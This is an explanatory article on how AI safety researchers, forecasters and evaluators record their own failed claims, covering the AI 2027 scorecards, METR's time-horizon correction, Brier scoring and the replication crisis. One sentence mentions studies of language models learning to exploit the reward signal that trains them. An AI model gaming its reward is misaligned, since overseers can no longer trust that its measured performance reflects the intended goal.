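# Public Records of Failed Claims in AI Safety Research

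## What a public record of failed claims is

A public record of failed claims is a list, kept by a researcher, forecaster or organisation, of their own published statements that turned out to be wrong. A few people and groups keep such lists in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, but most do not. This is also true in alignment research, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of this work appears in preprints (papers posted online before peer review), forum posts and company reports, and outside journals nobody has the job of telling later readers that a result turned out to be wrong.

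### The terms

A *ledger* is a standing public list where a person or organization records which of its own claims later failed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a small one for mathematics. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, on 372 problems. The next day it announced the withdrawal of three of them in the repository's history file, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Each withdrawal is a *retraction*, a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published claim or paper.

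A *correction* publicly changes a published claim without withdrawing the rest of the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Until early March 2026, the software that calculated these figures mistakenly included a penalty term. METR fixed the error, kept the method, and explained the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The rest of that note is an example of *self-falsification*, which means testing one's own published claim in a way that could refute it and reporting the result. METR varied the assumptions behind its time horizons to find out how much the published numbers depended on them.

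A *negative result* is a finding that a method or hypothesis did not do what its proponents hoped. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe one from privacy research in *Position*, a paper on how machine-learning conferences deal with error. A paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2022 proposed a technique for training models on condensed data without exposing the people in it. Carlini and colleagues then showed that the technique protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.

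A *scorecard* is a list of dated predictions, each later marked right, partly right or wrong. After 2025 ended, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for that year from *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

### Who can withdraw a claim

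A journal can retract a paper over its authors' objections. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose non-binding guidelines many journals follow, tells editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, even if the authors won't cooperate or a university inquiry is unfinished. While editors are still unsure, they can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand academic whose complaints have led to many retractions, objected in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE sets no deadline, and that a notice can take many months to appear after the decision to retract.

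Machine-learning conferences, where AI researchers publish most of their peer-reviewed work, have less power than that. Schaeffer and colleagues, who want the conferences to open a track for refutations, point out that the largest ones have no editorial board that could remove a paper after acceptance, no way to attach an erratum, and no way to compel authors to withdraw. They admit that part of their case rests on anecdote, but they support the point about withdrawal by citing the 2025 rules of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences.

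On arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use, the author starts the withdrawal of a paper. According to the help page *Withdrawing an article*, the author fills in a form and gives a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. The server then creates a new version of the paper with no text to download, while earlier versions stay readable under a banner announcing the withdrawal.

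An author can stall a withdrawal by doing nothing, as MIT found in 2025. A doctoral student there had posted a widely discussed paper on how AI affects scientific discovery. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The author had not submitted a withdrawal request as MIT had directed, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The biology server bioRxiv allows itself more discretion under its policy, *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), and may withdraw an article itself when the author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour.

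Company reports and forum posts lack even that much outside oversight. OpenAI produced the 722 manuscripts, hosted them and withdrew three, and no editor could have forced it to withdraw them. A forum post's author or the site's operators can leave it up, change it or remove it. Alignment research has had no journal of its own to fill the editor's role, though a group of researchers began setting one up in 2026.

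Retraction is also too severe for small faults. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) contrasts papers with software, where a bug leads to a patch and nobody's career suffers. A published paper can only be retracted or given a brief erratum that later readers may miss, so researchers hide their errors. This contrast fits journals better than preprints. arXiv gives every revision a new version number and keeps the old versions, as its help page *Submission Version Availability* explains. But authors who replace a paper don't have to describe the changes, though they must give a reason if they withdraw it.

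### What an entry should contain

A useful entry starts with the original wording and its date. A paraphrase written from memory after the failure tends to be milder than the original claim, and the date shows what the author could have known. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisited forecasts dated January 14, 2026 and judged, ten months before they were due, that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. The post also reports that the best model METR had measured when the forecasts were made succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around five hours, so readers can see what the forecasts started from and how far off they were.

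The record then states what failed, in enough detail for a specialist to check. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some retraction notices give no reason. Omitting the reason is also unfair to authors. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guide from the American standards body for publishers and libraries, defines retraction to cover honest error and naive mistakes as well as misconduct. But the psychologist Rohrer (2021) notes in *A self-correcting fallacy* that people tend to associate retraction with deliberate fraud. Rohrer adds that some researchers have proposed gentler labels such as "voluntary withdrawal", but a plain statement that the authors got a sign wrong would serve the same purpose.

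An entry should also name whoever found the fault. COPE's revised guidelines let journals credit an outsider in the notice, with that person's permission. Several volunteers who hunt for bad papers told Retraction Watch that they care more about getting the papers removed than about getting credit. But over many entries, the names also show whether an organisation catches its own mistakes or waits for others to find them.

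The easiest thing to leave out of a record is which later conclusions change. OpenAI included this, explaining that the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two failed because they used a construction that depended on it. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for how far a language model's answers drift from its usual ones when a user samples several and keeps the best. Other groups used the formula to study how models learn to exploit the reward signal that trains them, but it turned out to be a loose upper bound, not an equality. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew in 2025, no one had rechecked those studies with the right calculation to see how their results would change.

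### Four tests for a whole ledger

A list of well-made entries can still mislead, and a reader can put four tests to the list as a whole.

Records of failed claims differ in whether the author fixed the wording before anyone knew the outcome. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten falsifiable predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Preregistration serves the same purpose for experiments. Without some such commitment, the author decides what the claim was after the outcome is known, when it is most tempting to change it.

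A record of failed claims is easier to interpret if it also counts the claims that held up. The State of AI Report had graded 69 forecasts by its 2026 edition, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without the total, the 23 misses could be read as a sign of either poor forecasting or candor. With it, readers can calculate that 48% of the forecasts were fully right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Even with a total, a failure rate can mislead if it is calculated too early. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a rate of 0.4%, but after one day that mostly reflects how much mathematics anyone can check in a day.

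Someone who finds the original claim often can't get from there to the entry recording its failure. Researchers have cited the 2014 Doc2Vec paper, on representing documents as vectors, nearly 14,000 times. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet, as Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Rohrer says an amendment helps only if it is attached directly to the original, on the journal's site or in a database. NISO wants the status of a retracted paper to be visible to software as well as to people, and warns that unclear marking may keep invalidated work in circulation.

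If only the author can add entries to a record of failed claims, it will miss errors the author cannot see or would rather not see. Retraction Watch asks readers to report retractions missing from its database. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by a forum writer, goes further and grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the approach of superhuman AI. But outside entries can also do harm. Schaeffer and colleagues describe disputes on social media in which the author with more followers wins and unchecked accusations damage sound work. An outsider's entry therefore needs some checking before it goes in, and the author needs room to reply.

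### Findings, forecasts and promises

What counts as failure depends on the kind of statement. An empirical finding describes how things are, so if it is wrong, it was already wrong when it was published. A finding can also be partly wrong. A 2024 paper in *Nature* argued that AI models would degrade badly as they trained on text generated by earlier models. Later work found that the decline depended on training each model only on the previous model's output. Models trained on a mix of real and generated data degraded little or not at all. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom wrote those rebuttals, accept that the original conclusion follows from its assumption but call the assumption unrealistic. A record should list such a case as a correction to the claim's scope.

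A forecast can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out wrong. Forecasts also take time to judge. The scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essays marks some predictions wrong, leaves others open because their deadlines have not passed, and lists those for the 2030s as pending. Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to prove wrong. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, that does not refute the forecast. It takes a large batch of such forecasts to show whether events rated at 20% happen about one time in five.

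Promises about conduct differ from findings and forecasts because the person who makes the promise controls the outcome. If a developer promises to run a certain safety test before every release, the promise fails when the developer releases a model without the test. The failure is harder to see if the developer first rewrites the promise to make the test optional. An entry for a promise therefore needs the original text, every later rewording with its date, and what the developer did. Because findings, forecasts and promises fail in different ways, a single success rate across all three would mean very little.

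### The replication crisis

Most of the evidence on how scientists handle their own errors comes from fields that went through the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results. It began in psychology around 2011. Daryl Bem reported nine experiments as evidence that people can sense future events, other teams could not reproduce the effect, and at about the same time Diederik Stapel admitted to fabricating data, as *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* recounts. In 2015 a collaboration of 270 scientists published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97% of the originals but appeared in only 36% of the repeats, with effects about half the size, according to Fabry and Fischer (2015), in *Replication*. In biomedicine, *The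 new normal?* cites a replication rate of 11% for landmark cancer experiments, and *The role of replication studies in ecology* gives a range of 11% to 49% for preclinical work. The largest test so far, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated, though the rate ran from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which of 13 criteria was used. A failed repeat does not prove the original false, since the repeat may be the faulty one. Replication rates also differ between fields, and *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a higher rate than earlier estimates for a narrow set of very influential medical papers.

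Psychologists had argued over similar worries in the 1960s, but this time reform came quickly. Researchers blamed small samples, journals that preferred positive results, and the habit of re-running an analysis until something significant turned up. Many began to register their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data, and some journals began to accept papers, called registered reports, on the plan alone. Researchers also began to organise replications. The programme behind the 2026 study involved 865 researchers, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Its teams had their replication plans peer reviewed in advance, and the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. Almost all of this effort went into making new studies sounder or checking other people's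 old ones. Rohrer writes that many psychologists chose to keep quiet about flaws in their own earlier papers.

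## Forecasters and writers who grade themselves

Forecasters can't keep quiet about their mistakes as easily as experimenters can, because anyone can check a published prediction once its date passes. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes many dated predictions. It follows a fictional company from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2027.

### Grading AI 2027

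In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, a scenario they co-wrote. For each measurable prediction they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that six months of progress in the scenario took a year in reality. The AI Futures Project reported an overall pace of 65%, or a multiplier of 0.65.

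The forecasters can also use the multiplier to adjust the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

One of the worst misses concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real software problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score Lifland and Kokotajlo found was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 predicted. The deadline was also vague. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a forum post from July (wingspan, 2025), Lifland wrote that "mid 2025" meant the end of August and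 that he had never made this clear.

A few weeks made a large difference to the grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on September 29 and calls the prediction remarkably close. It also lists Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, so the two gradings disagree even about a single model's result. The prediction didn't specify a date or a rule for which reported score counts, and a benchmark prediction needs both.

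The combined figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, the computing power that AI companies use, which mostly grew on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to combine the predictions within each category first and then average the categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Suppose, for example, that seven compute predictions score 1.0 and four other categories hold two predictions each, all scoring 0.5. The average over predictions is 11/15, or 73%, but the average over categories is 3/5, or 60%, because compute gets one fifth of the weight instead of seven fifteenths.

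They had a sensible reason to average by category. They are mostly unsure how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and they can track capability directly. The choice also gave them the less flattering number. But they explained it in a footnote to the grading, after they had the results, and a less scrupulous forecaster could use the same freedom to raise a score. Publishing the weights with the predictions would have removed that freedom.

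Another low grade came from a revised estimate of past "uplift", which is how much AI tools speed up the work of building AI. After *AI 2027* came out, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for early 2025. Measured from the old estimate, a year of real improvement looks like almost none. Lifland made this point in an exchange at Second Thoughts, where he attributed the very low uplift grade mostly to the revision. The forecasters said in a comment at the AI Futures Project that the result was arguably too harsh on them. The grade is harsh as a measure of speed, but the original estimate was too high and readers had relied on it, so a record of failed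 claims should include that error separately.

The financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on the scenario's descriptive passages without giving them numerical scores. They judged most of the passages on pace and pointed out that one, about how companies train models, was already true when they wrote it. They conceded that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, not the three to nine they had imagined.

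By July 2026 they had more data, and added a line to the February post putting the pace at about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published on August 16, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At that pace, the scenario's automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%.

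The set of predictions changed between the two gradings, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discloses that the forecasters dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions. They also skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping a bad miss raises the average, while dropping predictions that were on schedule lowers it, so a reader would need both sets of grades to separate these effects from real change. The forecasters said their biggest error was a prediction about how much AI would occupy the public, though they wondered if they had picked a poor survey question to measure it. They also called the scenario's mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss", since China had not merged its AI projects as the chapter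 describes.

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The assessment changed direction in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They listed possible reasons for the model's error but said they could not settle on one.

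Eleven days later, an outside critic reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that *AI 2027* expects AI to manage are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. The earlier post measures the speed of one company's research, while Naam measures the length of task that AI can finish alone in real work. *AI 2027* can be much more accurate on one measure than on the other, and readers can't see that difference in a single figure such as 75%.

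### The misdrawn graph

The February grading has two scores for one prediction, the growth of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It grew either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on which forecast is used. The higher score comes from comparing it with a typical run of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, chosen from runs that match the scenario's dates. The lower score comes from comparing it with a curve on a graph that the forecasters published.

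*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* explains the difference. The forecasters had meant to draw a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that about 2.9. Infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.85) months, or just under 27, so the curve reaches infinity a little over two years from the start.

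The code applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 16 minutes becomes 256 minutes and then 65,536, instead of 32 and then 64. The resulting curve rose too fast through 2025 but was near the model's own runs by the start of 2027. The curve that AI models fell short of in 2025 was therefore too high.

The graph's second fault was that its curve was a simplified stand-in, so even if drawn correctly it would not have come from the forecasting model. A critic writing as titotal pointed this out in June 2025 and called it a "false graph". Lifland had intended to plot a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. The forecasters paid titotal a bounty for finding bugs in the model itself. Months after titotal's criticism, they discovered the drawing error on their own. They apologised and made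 a revised graph, marked as edited, that keeps the old curve and adds runs from the model.

By then people had used the graph as evidence. When new OpenAI models fell on its steep curve, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, cited this as support for one of its predictions. The forecasters now argue that the error understated their case, because the OpenAI models would have been above a typical run of the forecasters' actual model. They are right about the direction of the error, but readers in 2025 could not have known this.

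Both scores belong in the record, because reporting only the higher one would have left out a public error. Readers in April 2025 saw the steep curve, so the claim as published scores 0.66. The model's score, 1.04, matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the project's later forecasts.

The forecasters also keep a dated record of how far their own expectations have moved. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work is 2033 as of July 2025, after corrections to the model, and 2035 as of November 2025. In November 2026, he and his colleagues put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

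### Hit rates and base rates

Most scorecards use simpler verdicts than a multiplier. The State of AI Report, for example, grades forecasts as hits, partial hits or misses, adds a line of justification to each verdict, and leaves the forecast's original wording unchanged. A partial hit got the direction right but failed a condition, such as by naming the right trend and the wrong company. The report's writers grade their own forecasts and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. That advice matters most for the latest batch, ten forecasts made in 2025, which produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The batch scores 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit. Only eight of the 59 forecasts in the seven earlier batches were partial hits.

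The report also breaks down the 59 earlier forecasts by subject. With half credit, forecasts about industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, while geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. But the last two subjects had only four forecasts each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either to 63%. Many of the misses were right about the trend but too early. For example, in 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this a miss in 2024, and the spending came later.

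Whether an overall hit rate of 48% is good depends on the base rate, meaning how often such events happen. Suppose the press reports 100 possible company takeovers in a year and five go through. Someone who says "no" to every one is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the takeovers that happen. Someone who picks out ten and gets four right has a hit rate of only 40%, but has identified four of the five that went through. The State of AI Report makes the same argument about its own record, since it mostly predicts unusual events. The argument is probably right, but without a base rate for each forecast nobody can tell how much skill the 48% reflects.

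Forecasts stated as probabilities allow a stricter test called the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A survey of 421 people, organised by the website AI Digest, asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median answers of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from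 answering 50% each time. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the median forecasts were right on two of the three questions. The squared-error score is worse because the error on the 30% forecast is larger than the other two combined. Three related decisions by one company are too few to judge anyone's skill, and a fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

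A Brier score also needs to be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Suppose ten events each have a 10% chance, and one of them happens. A forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but that forecaster hasn't distinguished the event that happened from the other nine. A forecaster who says 40% for that event and 10% for the rest gets a better score of 0.045.

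The survey's other questions asked for numbers, so they show the size and direction of each error:

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
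| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, but the group still underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated how much the public would worry. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that tripling a correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later. Epoch AI also corrected its own table after publication, raising the OSWorld result from 66.3%, and marked the change.

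### Calling a forecast early

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest-running scorecards. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he has not changed the original predictions, and that they have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

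He also discusses things that no scorecard would show. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. He says he did not foresee this growth, and he had made no prediction about it. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200. He left out that prediction, which would have been a miss, because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency.

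In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from August 2026, Brooks (2026) drops the long tables of comments from future updates and settles seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. Six say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Some of these are safe, such as his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Others still depend on future events. He now counts as correct his prediction that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, because he can't see how Waymo could go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. His argument is good, but he has recorded a forecast about 2027 as a result.

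The seventh prediction was that there would be more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026. Brooks concludes that he was too optimistic, since one of the two companies has paused its flights and the other is still building new vehicles. Yet the introduction to the same post lists this prediction as one of two that proved correct, so a reader relying on it would miscount the correct predictions.

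He also relaxed his definition of "driverless", which had meant cars that no human helps. For the fifty-city prediction, he now accepts services in which remote staff can step in. This makes the event easier to achieve and his prediction easier to refute. But he loosened the term only for that prediction. He still lists as open his prediction that no driverless taxi will offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, before 2032. Under the looser definition, Waymo's present service would put it in serious doubt. About 18 months earlier, he had made a change that does help him, adding an intermediate verdict for technology that seems to have arrived but works differently from what its promoters promised.

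The wording "no earlier than" also protects a forecaster from being marked wrong when an event comes late. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark both "not wrong" when they pass. The State of AI Report would count an event that arrives years late as a miss, so comparing its hit rate with his would be meaningless.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, judged her January 2026 forecasts too conservative before the year was over. She had predicted the 50% time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and a March correction to METR's software lowered this to about 12. Both estimates were below her median, and the corrected one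 had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 test tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and ten months of the year remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Her explanation is more useful than the verdict because anyone can check the reasoning and apply it to other forecasts. She had started from the best model's five hours, applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year (roughly the trend since 2019) to get 20 hours, and then added a little. The trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the trend during 2025 alone about 54. She concluded that the most recent year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. She also warned that METR might not be able to build tasks long enough to measure the answer by December, in which case her forecast could never be properly graded.

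Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the same kind of error in his own work. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and projected where AI would be at the end of 2026 if trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges those projections too slow. By his count, professional forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

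### Scorecards by outsiders

An outsider who grades a forecast has no reputation at stake but has to guess what the forecaster meant. The forum writer who graded Aschenbrenner's essays in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* handled this by being strict about evidence. The essays had sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate in early 2026 was about $60 billion, so the writer refused to score this as a win despite favourable headlines. The writer left open Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which had 18 months left when the scorecard appeared.

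Outsiders also choose which predictions to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions. The only hit was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included AI making radiologists obsolete, AI writing 90% of code and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A 20% hit rate on a list of bold claims is weak evidence about AI forecasting in general. The ledger also grades a forecast that missed by months the same as one that missed by many years. Todd, who accounts for delay, formed a much better opinion of company leaders.

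Vague predictions cause the opposite problem. The AI Prophecy Index, another outside tracker, describes several 2026 incidents as direct instances of Cotra's warning that AI agents cause real-world trouble faster than safety work and government can respond. The index's version of the warning has no date or threshold, so almost any incident would fit.

Outside graders are sometimes more lenient than forecasters who grade themselves. The outside reader of *AI 2027* forgave a short delay on SWE-bench that Lifland and Kokotajlo counted against themselves. Their strictness is some evidence of good faith, but outside checks are still needed, since an outsider, titotal, was the first to object to the graph.

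### Standing lists of mistakes

Scorecards cover predictions with dates, but writers and organisations also make many other kinds of errors. A few keep a separate page for these. Scott Alexander's page, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists cases where he got a major part of a post wrong and someone convinced him of it. He leaves out small slips, errors in his link round-ups, and failed predictions, the last partly because he graded his predictions in separate annual posts for years. Readers who judge his reliability by the mistakes page alone will therefore miss his failed forecasts, and the misses in *AI 2027* would not qualify for the page.

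GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses its mistakes page mainly to record faults in how it behaved and worked. Entries describe how it fell short and what it did in response. One of the oldest is about its founders, who promoted GiveWell in blog comments in 2007 without properly disclosing who they were. 80,000 Hours has used its own list to record errors of strategy, such as letting the public associate it too closely with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

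Admissions like these are hard for outsiders to grade. Whether a charity put too much weight on one message is a matter of judgement, and the charity is judging itself, usually years later. The pages also list failures without counting the decisions that worked. But unlike a table of hits and misses, they show donors and other readers what the organisation changed after it found the error.

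## Evaluators and modellers who corrected published numbers

Readers can check a dated forecast when its date arrives, but an error in a benchmark score or a statistical model's output can remain until somebody goes back to the code or the test questions. METR, the AI Futures Project and the research group Epoch AI have each corrected such errors in numbers that other people were already quoting.

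### METR's penalty term

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an AI model's passes and failures. Its test suite has about 230 tasks, and each task has a length, which is the time a human expert needs for it. The model attempts each task several times, and METR's software then fits this formula to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

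The software should have picked the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, as METR explains, it maximised this instead:

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and often use one to stop a model from fitting noise. This one pushed β below the value the data supported, so every curve was slightly too flat.

Flattening the curve raises a strong model's 50% time horizon because most of the evidence about the model concerns the part of the curve above 50%. The model passes most of the suite, and no task is longer than 30 hours, so little evidence constrains the far end. Suppose the results fix the curve at 75% success on two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at about 12.5 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it falls to 50% at 14.7 hours. The 80% time horizon instead falls from 74 minutes to 71.

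The penalty tended to lower the 50% time horizon of weak models, because most of the evidence about them comes from tasks they fail. The mistake therefore widened the gap between old and new models, which would have made progress look a little faster than it was.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell about 17%, from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra gives the earlier figure in a footnote to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The largest fall among recent models was about 20%. Earlier models' 50% time horizons changed less, but their 80% time horizons changed more. METR left the penalty in the code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

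The correction was small next to the margin of error. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* reported METR's original interval as six to nearly 98 hours, and the corrected interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. A reader who had taken the original interval seriously had little to revise, but AIgazine put the 14.5-hour estimate in its headline. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the time-horizon work's main authors had warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

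### What readers of the chart could see

METR's public chart is on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which ends with a dated list of updates. The entry for March 3 reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It gives no figures, cause or list of affected models. Between March 2 and March 4, the page's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by about two and a half hours, but readers had to scroll past a long set of frequently asked questions to learn that METR had fixed something. Later readers could not tell from the list that the estimate had ever been higher. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, mentions "a modelling error correction" at the end of a sentence about other publications and links to a thread on X.

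METR's Alexander Barry gave the full explanation in his March 20 note. He wrote that finding one clear mistake raises the worry that there are others, and he tested several possibilities. He concentrated on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the test suite, so its result depended most on the assumptions.

| Opus 4.6 under different choices | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | about 14.5 hours |
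| Corrected, as published | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The nine-hour figure is the strangest. Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which improved its results, but its time horizon fell by a quarter. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Such failures are nearly impossible under the formula, so the software flattens the whole curve to fit them, which has the same effect as the penalty. Once Barry removed the failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

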